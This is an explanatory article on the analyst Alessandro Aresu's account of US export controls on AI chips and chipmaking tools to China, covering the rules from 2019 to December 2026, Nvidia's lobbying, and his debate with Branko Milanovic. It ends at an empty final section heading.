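# Alessandro Aresu on US chip export controls and China's access to AI computing power

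## Who Aresu is and what the United States has restricted

Alessandro Aresu is an Italian analyst and government adviser who studies the companies and factories behind digital technology. He argues that national security now shapes the economies of the United States and China more than any other political concern, and he sees US limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China as one result. He also stresses that China is the manufacturing superpower of its time, as the Soviet Union was not during the Cold War. His 2025 book is titled *La Cina ha vinto* (China Has Won).

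The US restrictions are export controls, government rules that forbid selling listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence to do so. They matter for artificial intelligence because training and using AI models requires compute, the processing power that chips in data centres supply.

### Career and books

Aresu comes from Cagliari in Sardinia and trained as a philosopher. The regional newspaper L'Unione Sarda calls him a philosopher of law and a pupil of Guido Rossi, Massimo Cacciari and Enzo Bianchi in *Alessandro Aresu*, an interview about his 2022 book. Aresu says in the interview that he met Lucio Caracciolo, the founder of the geopolitical journal *Limes*, while studying philosophy, and that supply chains were a natural next step in his research. He became a scientific adviser to *Limes*, where he has covered geoeconomics and political risk.

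Aresu has combined writing with government work. Comune di Modena's *Profilo di Alessandro Aresu*, an early biographical note, lists him in the economy minister's office and as an adviser to the prime minister's office and the foreign and education ministries. He joined the board of the Italian Space Agency in October 2014 and sat on a government committee on foreign investment. He was later counsellor to Mario Draghi, who was prime minister from February 2021 to October 2022. A profile published before his 2024 book by the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a French research group, lists him as chief of policy staff at the Ministry of University and Research and notes that his opinions are strictly personal.

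Law came before chips in his published work. Aresu, in *Geopolitica della protezione* (Geopolitics of Protection), a *Limes* article, drew on a 2018 study he had written with M. Negro about how the United States screens foreign investment for security risks. Four books followed that bear on the chip controls:

- *Le potenze del capitalismo politico* (The Powers of Political Capitalism, 2020), on the United States and China. Political capitalism is a term he takes from the sociologist Max Weber for an economy steered by political aims.
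- *Il dominio del XXI secolo* (The Dominion of the 21st Century, 2022), on what its subtitle calls the invisible war over technology.
- *Geopolitica dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence, 2024), a business history of AI, with Nvidia at its centre.
- *La Cina ha vinto* (2025), much shorter than the 2024 book and aimed at a wider public.

Aresu told Reda (2024), in *Geopolitica dell'Intelligenza artificiale*, that the first three books form a series. He described two ways to approach the subject, through legal instruments such as sanctions, export controls and investment screening, and through the companies along the technology supply chains, including Huawei, Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Perulli (2025), in the review *La Cina ha vinto?*, writes that the fourth book reads more like a novel than an essay and takes the viewpoint of Wang Huning, the Chinese political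 theorist and senior party official who toured the United States in 1988. Perulli credits the title's slogan to Michael Froman, a former US trade official, and complains that the book features many powerful people but almost no workers. Giuntini (2026), in another review, *La Cina ha vinto*, is warmer and describes the book as a mixture of learned popularisation and theoretical ambition.

Aresu continues to write about the subject in an Italian newsletter on Substack. Start Magazine, an Italian business site that republishes some of the pieces, calls the newsletter *Political Capitalism*. In early 2026 he published several essays there on ASML and China, according to the listing in Reletter's *Alessandro Aresu*.

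### How an AI chip comes to exist

Aresu told Reda that the public's biggest misunderstanding about AI is overlooking its physical side. He said people picture small groups working magic in San Francisco offices, when they should picture factories, water, copper and steel. The export controls act on this physical side.

Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips, designs them with specialised software but owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to a contract manufacturer, or foundry, and uses TSMC in Taiwan for its most advanced products. Machines there build the circuit on a disc of silicon in hundreds of steps, repeatedly coating the disc, projecting a pattern onto it with light, etching away material and adding new layers. Engineers call each generation of manufacturing methods a node. AI chips depend on advanced nodes, which fit more transistors into the same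 area. Older, or mature, nodes are good enough for the chips in cars, appliances and many other products.

The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet lithography, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines. ASML relies on optics from Zeiss in Germany. Older lithography machines can reach some advanced nodes by exposing the same layer several times, but this adds steps and causes more defects. American and Japanese firms dominate other tools, such as those for etching and depositing layers.

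Memory is a separate branch of the supply chain. An AI processor spends much of its time fetching data, so manufacturers mount stacks of fast memory chips, known as high-bandwidth memory, beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States have supplied nearly all of this memory. Packaging plants join the processor and memory, and Nvidia increasingly sells the result as part of a complete computing system. Aresu therefore calls Nvidia a sort of head of the supply chain.

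A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few firms that cutting it off stops everyone further along. ASML's machines, TSMC's factories and Nvidia's designs are all chokepoints to some degree, though only Nvidia is American. Washington can still restrict the other two companies because almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software. It does this through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology.

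### From Huawei to the AI diffusion rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. In May 2019 it put Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone networks and smartphones, on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that sellers need a licence to supply with controlled goods. Huawei could still design its own chips and have TSMC make them. BIS stopped this in May 2020 by applying the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's designs, and in August 2020 it extended the restriction to other companies' chips made with American technology. In December 2020 it added SMIC, China's largest foundry, to the list and said it would normally refuse licences for equipment needed only at the most advanced nodes.

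After these measures against named companies, the rules of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole. BIS required a licence, which it would normally deny, for any sale to China of chips above set limits on processing speed and on the speed of links between chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its best AI processors, exceeded both limits. The rules also restricted tools for Chinese factories making logic chips at roughly 14 to 16 nanometres or below, or advanced memory, and barred American citizens and residents from helping such factories without a licence. Civilian buyers faced the same limits as military ones. Because the limits were fixed, the gap between the chips China could buy and the best available would grow with each new generation.

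Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower links that fell just under the limit. In October 2023, BIS dropped the test of link speed and relied instead on total processing performance (a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles) and performance per area. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a trade-law bulletin from that week, describes the package as closing loopholes in the 2022 rule. BIS also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Nvidia then designed the H20, with much less processing power but plenty of fast memory.

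In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, added two dozen types of chipmaking equipment to its controls and put about 140 more organisations on the Entity List. China retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These metals are used in chips and military equipment.

The last large measure under Biden, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, applied worldwide. It sorted countries into tiers, with easy access to chips for close allies, quotas for most others and no access for countries under US arms embargoes. It also brought some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, under export control for the first time. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Days before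 the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a new one. The old rule remained in the regulations for another year and a half, and lawyers could not be sure which parts still applied.

### Sales to China under Trump

Policy on the H20 changed direction twice in 2025. In April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China, which stopped the trade. In July it promised the licences. The economic adviser Kevin Hassett defended the decision as a way to keep China from getting ahead in making the best chips (Reuters, *US allowed Nvidia chip shipments to China to go forward, Hassett says*, 2025). In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. L'Indipendente's *Per tonare a vendere i chip in Cina, le aziende dovranno pagare* (2025) objected that this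 amounted to a tax on exports, which the US constitution forbids.

On 30 September 2025 BIS published the affiliates rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. After President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce, BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, as recorded in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal. According to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026), the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

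Trump made the larger concession in December 2025, when he said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. BIS wrote this into its licensing policy in January 2026 and began to judge applications one by one. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), the buyer must screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote use, and the applicant must name remote users from China and several other countries. A laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves the United States, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan has to go through the United States to reach China. Washington now charges a 25% import tariff when the chip enters the United States, instead of taking a share of export revenue.

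AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. By then Chinese authorities were also limiting sales. They had discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025, citing security worries, and they held back the H200 as part of their drive to replace foreign suppliers with Chinese ones. They began to admit H200s only in August 2026, case by case, under their own import licences. James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of those had to stay outside the mainland.

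By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

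### The rules in force in December 2026

The H200 permission concerned chips that go to China, but during 2026 BIS turned to chips that Chinese companies use elsewhere. On Sunday 31 May it issued guidance that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is in another country. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), two trade lawyers, called the weekend release rare. Until further notice, the guidance let genuine data-centre operators keep using chips they already had (BIS, 2026).

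A Chinese company could still rent computing time in a data centre that someone else owned, in Malaysia for example, without taking possession of a chip. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from overseas rental by the end of 2027.

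BIS restricted this in an interim final rule, a form that takes effect before the public can comment. It filed the rule on 16 November 2026, days after Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive following reports of a relationship with a Chinese business associate under scrutiny in Washington. (He returned later that month, after Trump had lobbied the company.) News reports described a rule about data centres in embargoed countries, but its scope is wider. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out what has applied since 19 November:

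- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach it.
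- Data centres that already provided this much compute to such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, as Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported.
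- Foundries have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a designer without US approval is not a restricted AI chip.
- Most of the AI diffusion rule is formally gone. The worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips stays.

Operators cannot easily split a contract to stay under the threshold, because BIS adds together data centres that work as one network. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims in the rule about the legality of earlier rental deals are open to challenge.

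China's Commerce Ministry said the rule broke the understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended the suspension of its own ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports, also to 10 January.

Congress may soon add to the controls by statute. Three bills have been under consideration for the annual defence bill since the summer, and Beijing was already protesting in July, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act concerns ways to check where exported chips end up, and the MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to align their limits on chipmaking tools with American ones. Political Wire reported in *Tim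 Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) that Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time on 3 December. His approval was the last the sponsors needed to attach the bills, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress had not yet voted on the package, and US policy still allowed H200 sales case by case, although Nvidia had stopped making the chip.

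## Why Aresu thinks the United States denies technology to China

Aresu begins his explanation with a remark that Alan Greenspan, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, made in 2007, fifteen years before the main chip rules. A Swiss newspaper had asked Greenspan which candidate he preferred in the coming US presidential election. He replied that global market forces had largely replaced policy decisions. "National security aside, it hardly makes any difference who will be the next president," he said.

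Scholars such as the historian Adam Tooze and the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck have cited Greenspan's remark as evidence that markets had pushed politics aside. In *De-risking and tech supply chains*, a working paper on Europe's place in the US-Chinese contest, Aresu (2023) agrees, but he thinks the revealing words are "national security aside". Greenspan mentioned security almost by accident, as a dull matter for generals, far from the economy. Aresu argues that for a global military power this exception was never small, and that it has since grown to determine much of economic policy.

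### How national security spreads

Part of the reason is technical. In a *Limes* essay of November 2018, Aresu pointed out that attackers can reach household appliances, vehicles and factories once these go online. Governments then begin to treat a lot of previously ignored infrastructure as critical, and they gain new grounds to intervene in the companies that build it.

Rivalry with China is the other part of Aresu's explanation. Xi Jinping told Chinese scientists and engineers in 2014 that the country had to master core technologies itself to protect its economy and its defence. Aresu expects the escalation to continue as long as China pursues technological independence and the United States defends its lead. American allies have also come to treat economic matters as security matters. When Germany presented its first national security strategy in June 2023, its foreign minister, Annalena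 Baerbock, counted heating, children's medicine and working smartphones as part of security.

Aresu told Reda in 2024 that security was no longer one political factor among several and now "devours" politics. According to Perulli's review in *Cina-Usa* (2023), Aresu's 2022 book goes further, presenting national security as the real political rhythm of the world, a normal condition that no longer needs an emergency to justify it. The review says the book also predicts that every large democracy will invoke national security more often.

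### The dispute with Branko Milanovic

Max Weber used the term political capitalism for ancient societies in which political power and economic needs were closely bound together. Aresu updated it in an October 2020 essay, reprinted in Aspen Institute Italia's *The future of NATO* (2021). He applies it to states that use trade, finance and technology for political ends, label foreign companies as enemies because of their location or owners, compete over technical standards, and let security officials restrict economic freedom. His test is how closely economic aims and security needs are entwined, whether genuinely or as a pretext, rather than whether the state owns companies.

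Aresu thinks the United States meets that test, and he disagrees here with the economist Branko Milanovic. In *Capitalism, Alone* (2019) Milanovic divides the world between a liberal capitalism, led by the United States, and a political capitalism, led by China. Aresu objects that this leaves no place for the American security state. He points to hundreds of military bases abroad, a navy that protects world trade, an agreed defence budget of $886 billion for 2024 and about $100 billion of military research. He had written in 2020 that a country with such commitments cannot let markets alone govern it and has to keep its military and technological lead, if necessary by intervening forcefully in those markets. He grants that the United States has a vibrant private sector and that companies strongly influence its politics, so he calls it a democratic variety of political capitalism.

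Aresu and Milanovic's disagreement is partly about the meaning of "political capitalism". Milanovic's criteria include a state that can overrule business in the national interest, which describes American chip policy well enough, but they also include the absence of a binding rule of law, which does not describe it. Aresu cites *Ralls v. CFIUS*, a 2014 case about a Chinese-owned company whose wind farm project President Obama had blocked, for the principle that nobody has a vested right to trade with the United States. But Ralls won a central point on appeal when the judges held that the government had denied it due process by withholding the unclassified evidence. American courts also stopped the first attempts to ban TikTok, though in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a later law against it.

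Aresu recognizes that China and the United States treat business differently. He wrote in 2018 that Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, was free to make chips or retire to the beach but could not act against the Communist Party's goals. Nvidia's chief executive, by contrast, has publicly attacked US government policy and later won concessions. Aresu's broad use of the term "political capitalism" therefore helps explain why Washington restricts its own exporters, but Milanovic's narrower use better explains why those exporters can fight back.

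### Old laws and new instruments

The United States already had tools for economic war. Among those still in force, Aresu lists the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, from the First World War, and the Defense Production Act of 1950, from the Korean War. He also includes a system of sanctions based on the dollar's global role. The list shows a tradition more than a direct legal source for the chip rules, which rest mainly on a newer law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

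Semiconductors entered this tradition because of Japan. In 1986 Japan's Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, a pioneering American chipmaker. The Commerce and Defense departments objected, and a Pentagon official, Stephen Bryen, warned that the United States might end up with no chip industry. The dispute led Congress to amend the Defense Production Act so that the president could block foreign takeovers on security grounds. Aresu tells this story at length in the 2018 essay. It supports his view that the concern with technological leadership is older than the rivalry with China, since Japan was an ally.

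His account of the American motive has changed little since that essay. He wrote there that national security, for an empire, is whatever the empire wants it to be. At the time Chinese factories made 16% of the chips used in China, and the Party's plans called for 40% by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Aresu described preventing this increase as an "indirect" objective of US national security. But in 2018 he was interested in investment screening as the means. Obama had blocked a Chinese fund from buying the American business of the German firm Aixtron in 2016, and Trump had blocked the sale of Lattice Semiconductor in 2017.

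By January 2023, three months after the first countrywide chip rules, Aresu was describing a more aggressive policy. In a joint interview, *Capitalismes politiques en guerre* (Aresu, de Catheu and Gressani, 2023), he said that the United States was using its hold on the early stages of the supply chain to put China's chip industry in a straitjacket, by refusing it intellectual property and essential machines. He placed this policy in a longer history that included Britain's nineteenth-century restrictions on exporting technology and skilled labour, and Western governments' joint controls on exports to the Soviet bloc. Given that history, the decades of open trade after 1991 look like an interruption in the use of export controls.

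The July 2023 working paper describes the same motive but focuses much more on how the controls hurt American companies and on what the controls cannot achieve.

### Accepting losses to cause larger ones

Aresu considers export controls the most significant American tool, and describes them as a way of imposing costs on US companies in order to do much more damage to China. The government picks a product that China needs and that is controlled by American firms or by foreign firms dependent on American technology, then forbids its sale to China. The seller loses one market, but the buyer may lose everything it planned to make with the product. Aresu writes that this is Greenspan's world in reverse, with policy decisions replacing market forces.

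The case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, shows how uneven the losses can be. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had broken a settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea, and barred it from buying American products for seven years. Qualcomm and Intel lost a customer, while ZTE announced within weeks that it was ceasing its main operations. ZTE survived because Xi asked Trump to intervene and Trump softened the terms. In August those terms included an American-appointed monitor with wide access to the company.

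Such a control requires knowing who depends on whom. In 2021, Cheng Ting-Fang and Lauly Li, two Taiwanese reporters at *Nikkei Asia* whom Aresu greatly admires, reported on an audit at Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of memory chips. Hundreds of people there had spent two years tracing the origin of everything the company used, down to the screws and bearings in its machines. Aresu concludes that the Commerce Department did not need secret intelligence to design the 2022 controls, because such reporting already showed where Chinese firms were trying to replace foreign suppliers and how hard they found it.

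The paper gives no figure for what American companies lose, but an example emerged two years later. In April 2025, after Washington demanded a licence for exports of the H20 chip, Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments. It eventually booked $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials. The loss was so large because Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and had no comparable market for it elsewhere.

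The charge illustrates only the first half of Aresu's formula. It doesn't measure which AI models Chinese companies could not train or run without the chip, and Beijing was itself discouraging purchases within months. Not every ban costs the seller this much, either. CSIS's *Export Controls* recounts that when Washington relaxed the rules on the H200, some analysts feared Nvidia would use scarce manufacturing capacity for China at the expense of American customers. If they were right, a ban on the H200 would have cost Nvidia comparatively little, because it could have used the same capacity to make other chips and sell them at home.

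Aresu thinks a government should work out beforehand how far its companies depend on Chinese revenue, and then either offer them alternatives or let them "feel the pain". He also warns that security policy has little influence over demand. Defence accounts for less than 1% of the semiconductor market by his figure, so the Pentagon cannot replace the customers lost to export controls or easily steer the industry towards its own needs. A 2021 White House review of supply chains complained that the Defense Department could not secure its access to the most advanced chips, and that a government laboratory had switched a planned supercomputer from Intel to TSMC because Intel was late. Aresu suspects that the second complaint was mainly a message to Intel.

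The figure is a weaker argument against denying China technology. Washington can forbid chip sales without being a large buyer, and the boom in commercial AI has since given Nvidia far more demand outside China than any defence ministry could. Washington's limited demand is a bigger problem for attempts to rebuild chip production in the United States, which need customers for decades.

### Janet Yellen's defence

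Janet Yellen, then US treasury secretary, gave the official case for the controls in a speech at Johns Hopkins University on 20 April 2023. She said the United States had a vital interest in keeping certain technologies from China's military and security services, and would keep the controls even where they harmed American economic interests. She also said they were not meant to win a commercial advantage or to "stifle China's economic and technological modernization".

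Aresu quotes the speech without calling it insincere, and he agrees with Yellen that the United States accepts economic losses for the sake of security. But he calls the military purpose blurry and very hard to define. If an AI tool can have a military use, he asks, does everything related to AI become national security? He had already told L'Unione Sarda that almost all high technology mixes civilian and military systems. In the working paper, he compares the place of national security in today's world to the place of pink in Barbie's world.

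Yellen's defence is much stronger for the Chinese economy as a whole than for advanced computing. Trade between the two countries reached a record in 2022, as Aresu himself notes, and the rules issued that October left most production of older chips unrestricted. In advanced computing, however, the rules made no exception for civilian buyers. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said in September 2022 that it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. A policy of maximising the lead has to slow China's modernisation in that field, whatever the motive. Yellen can answer that this is a side effect of protecting security, but Aresu's phrase from 2018, an indirect objective, seems closer to what Sullivan described.

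Aresu's objection, as he first put it, is also too sweeping. A rule can be precise even if its purpose is vague, and the 2022 limits applied to the most powerful processors and to advanced chipmaking, not to everything related to AI. But his worry is more convincing now than it was in 2023, because Washington has since extended the controls to fast memory, briefly to model weights and now to rented computing time. Officials could justify each extension with the same argument about military use, which has no obvious limit.

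The Trump administration has undermined another part of Yellen's defence, her promise not to compromise on security. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* treats the H20 licences of 2025 as an attempt to return to the approach used before October 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, former US officials have objected to what they see as trading security decisions for trade concessions or government revenue. Yellen could speak only for the administration she served, but the purpose of the controls was no clearer three years later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that Washington had not yet decided what the controls should ultimately achieve or how to measure their success.

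These sales are also hard to reconcile with Aresu's claim that national security takes over the rest of politics, because a president licensed a strong AI chip for China and charged a fee on it. They fit better with another part of his theory, in which companies negotiate with the state over what security requires.

### Nvidia's place at the table

Aresu discussed bargaining between governments and large technology companies as one of the three subjects of the 2018 essay, noting that Amazon's lobbying spending had risen by 400% since 2012. In 2023 he applied the idea to chips, writing that once controls reduce companies' revenue, the government enters a continuous negotiation in which each part of the industry wants its say. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had just warned in the *Financial Times* of enormous damage to American technology companies. Aresu thought Nvidia's success would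 probably give it more influence over how the rules were designed.

For a while this looked doubtful. Nvidia openly attacked the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, and Fortune (2025) guessed that Huang might soon visit Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida residence. But Phenomenal World (2025) later recalled that when the new administration asked for public comments on its AI strategy in March, no large technology company dared to propose selling leading American AI hardware to China. In the spring Huang told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the rules were pushing American chipmakers out of the world's largest market and that Huawei was stepping in. Nolan (2025) reported his appeal in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, along with Nvidia's public quarrel with the AI company Anthropic, which wanted stricter controls and had warned about smuggling.

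Huang met Trump in early July, and Nvidia had its H20 licences by August, after what Saari, a policy fellow at the AI Now Institute, calls an arduous lobbying campaign. The Wire China (2025) observed that Huang had by then found a way to bypass the bureaucracy and make deals directly with the president. In early December, Huang was on Capitol Hill while Trump considered whether to allow H200 sales to China. The National (2025) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren complained about the closed meetings and demanded that Huang testify under oath. Trump announced later that month that he would allow the sales.

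Aresu was right about the direction, though he seems to have expected a more orderly process, with officials and companies learning from each round of rules. Huang gained his influence through personal access to one man, the president, and that access has not given Nvidia control of the policy. BIS still issued its data-centre rule in November 2026, and the Blackwell ban now before Congress would take part of the decision away from the president.

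## What Aresu says the controls do to Chinese chipmaking and AI

While Nvidia bargained in Washington, Chinese companies had to work out what they could still buy and what they would have to make themselves. According to Perulli's review, Aresu's 2022 book covers several of them, including Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker Yangtze Memory (YMTC). Perulli writes that American pressure grew quickly from 2018. The US government first tried to hold back China's advance in 5G mobile networks. It then targeted Chinese chipmakers' suppliers and customers. It got ASML to withhold from SMIC the machines needed to make chips below 7 nanometres, and in 2022 it told Apple not to buy chips from YMTC.

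Perulli himself doubts that the controls will stop China or even delay it, and he does not attribute this doubt to Aresu. He expected Chinese universities to award 77,000 doctorates a year in science and engineering by 2025, against 40,000 in the United States, and he thinks China has already moved ahead. He also mentions that sanctions on Russia worked quickly. The world's chip exports to the country fell by 90%, which hurt its aerospace and defence industries. But Russia had no chip industry comparable to China's.

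### The end of Made in China 2025

In the July 2023 working paper, Aresu described the 2022 controls as an attempt to "decapitate" China's push for self-sufficiency, the aim of replacing foreign suppliers with Chinese ones throughout the chip supply chain. He did not say that the attempt had succeeded. He wrote that the US and China were both trying to build separate "national security spheres". He thought both would find this extremely hard because the supply chain includes hundreds and sometimes thousands of companies, many of them critical to several processes.

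Aresu wrote that the "comfortable world" of Made in China 2025, the industrial plan Beijing launched in 2015, no longer existed. In that world, the Communist Party could plan China's rise in industries such as chips and robotics and use the size of the Chinese market to achieve it. Foreign companies that wanted access to the market formed joint ventures and transferred technology, and Chinese competitors then gradually replaced their products. Aresu partly blamed Beijing for the end of this period, because it had advertised its goals and provoked a response. He cited Lou Jiwei, a former Chinese finance minister, who had publicly dismissed the plan as talk and a waste of taxpayers' money.

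Export controls that cut off American machines make Chinese self-sufficiency more urgent but harder to reach, because chipmakers can replace foreign equipment gradually only while foreign companies keep selling it. A chipmaker can try a Chinese etching machine on one production line while American machines run the others, and the Chinese supplier improves with each order. If Washington stops the American deliveries, the chipmaker needs substitutes that work immediately for every step it cannot otherwise cover.

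Aresu sees YMTC's audit of its suppliers as evidence of both China's resolve to replace foreign technology and the difficulty of doing so. The company began the audit around 2019, the year Washington put Huawei on the Entity List and about three years before the countrywide chip rules. Fear of controls was therefore driving Chinese companies to look for domestic replacements before the main controls existed, though Xi had already called for mastery of core technologies in 2014. The audit extended to the suppliers of YMTC's suppliers, and executives travelled from Wuhan to Beijing to discuss the findings with the central government. YMTC could trace the origin of every screw and lens, but it still had to find someone in China who could make them.

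### Older chips and the cost to Europe

Aresu warns in one sentence of the paper that American controls on advanced nodes strengthen China in mature nodes, where it competes with European companies. He gives this as an example of the unintended effects of export controls, which he asks European officials to study.

He does not explain the mechanism, but it is easy to infer. Beijing still wanted to spend heavily on chip factories, so money and engineers went into older types of chips, because China could still buy the machines to make them. The largest European chipmakers, Infineon, STMicroelectronics and NXP, sell mainly to carmakers and other industrial customers, who mostly use these older types. Each new Chinese factory that makes them adds to the supply and can push down prices.

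It is harder to tell how much of this competition the controls caused, because Aresu gives no figures that separate their effect from that of China's goal of self-sufficiency. He argues in the same paper that European companies have badly underestimated this goal, and that they are under an illusion if they expect to keep an edge over Chinese competitors while sharing technology with them. On that view, Chinese companies would eventually have competed in the market for older chips even without the controls. The controls probably made them do so sooner and on a larger scale, by closing off the more ambitious alternative.

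Europe has little say over the controls because Washington decides what to restrict. The EU treaty leaves national security to each member state, so Europe finds it harder to respond as a bloc when more of the economy becomes a security question. Aresu expects countries without important technology companies to demand something in return for helping to pay for other countries' industries. In 2023 he still proposed remedies, including a better European policy on export controls and officials who understand supply chains. A year later he told Reda that Europe had no room for a significant role in the technological contest. He advised it to identify the industrial niches where it remains strong, such as industrial gases and chemicals, and to defend them with more investment and lighter regulation.

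### Compute and the case for Nvidia's view

In *Jensenmania*, Aresu (2024) recalls that he first took serious notice of Nvidia's Jensen Huang while writing his 2022 book, in which Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, has a central role. He had watched a three-hour debate from 2017 in which TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, questioned the heads of the companies that depended on his factories.

Aresu told Reda in 2024 that the acceleration of AI depends on computing infrastructure. He called this Nvidia's thesis and pointed out that it suits Nvidia's interests, but said the company was right "for now". He noted that John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton had just won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks that was about forty years old. Researchers had since made important advances, such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, but Aresu attributed the leap in AI partly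 to data and largely to computing power. He added that Nvidia was about to earn $100 billion in a year from data centres, a business it had barely begun fifteen years earlier.

The history of AI is better evidence than Nvidia's revenue that progress depends on computing power. If the central ideas existed for decades without producing anything like current models, something else must have been missing, and computing power is a good candidate. Nvidia's revenue shows only that its customers believe this. They are acting on what engineers call the scaling law, the tendency of models to improve with more compute and data, which Aresu describes as an investment hypothesis. He also allows that progress may be stalling and that researchers may have to find something beyond the Transformer.

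Aresu argues that more powerful computing infrastructure costs more, so AI development concentrates in the few companies that can afford it. Even venture capital funds often cannot. He sees one group of such companies in the United States and a smaller, separate one in China, both needing the same supply chain of chip factories and data centres. Chinese companies therefore start with less money and, because of the controls, cannot freely buy the best chips. Aresu did not draw this conclusion in the interview, but it follows from what he said.

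### Factories and engineers

Aresu's comments in the same interview also support the opposite conclusion. He calls China the manufacturing superpower, a description he takes from the economist Richard Baldwin. China is central to the world's supply chains as both a producer and a market, so an American policy that isolates it also disrupts companies everywhere else.

China also trains more scientists and engineers than any other country. The United States is better at attracting them, but Aresu wonders whether political tension will reduce the flow of Chinese researchers that American technology companies have relied on. In *Geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 interview with the pharmaceutical trade magazine Making Pharma Industry, he named the geography of talent and the structure of computing infrastructure as the two main forces in the contest. He said the United States had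 the advantage in attracting people and capital, and China in training people and in industry. He found it hard to imagine either side gaining a definitive lead.

These claims can both be true if they apply to different periods, though they seem to conflict. If compute decides the contest, technology denial, the policy of keeping a rival from obtaining or making a technology, should do serious damage, but if engineers and factories decide it, denial can only delay China until it makes the chips itself. Chinese AI companies cannot get as much compute as they want today, but chips are manufactured goods, and Chinese industry may supply them later. The effect of denial would then depend on how long the delay lasts, and Aresu does not say in either interview how many years that would be.

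Aresu's favourite comparison, with the car industry, is less helpful here than it looks. He told Reda that Volkswagen and other German carmakers assumed the Chinese would go on buying their cars indefinitely, while Chinese competitors such as BYD grew alongside them. By then BYD had almost a million employees, more than 110,000 of them in research and development. But China's car companies grew in an open market, where they had foreign partners nearby and could buy almost any machine or component. Aresu declared in 2023 that those conditions were over for chips. BYD's success shows what Chinese companies can do with scale when nobody cuts off their supplies, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast they can replace ASML.

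How much a delay matters depends on what one expects from AI. Aresu does not believe the contest will have a decisive moment, whereas someone who thinks a lead of two or three years could settle it will consider such a delay very valuable. In the 2025 interview he accused people in Silicon Valley of announcing "decisive dates", such as 2027, purely to make money. He expects the outcome to depend on who controls the key points in the supply chain and how widely industry adopts AI. He also thinks data centres cannot keep growing at the same rate and that AI companies will turn increasingly to robotics. China's factories would be a more direct advantage there than in training language models.

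### What *La Cina ha vinto* adds

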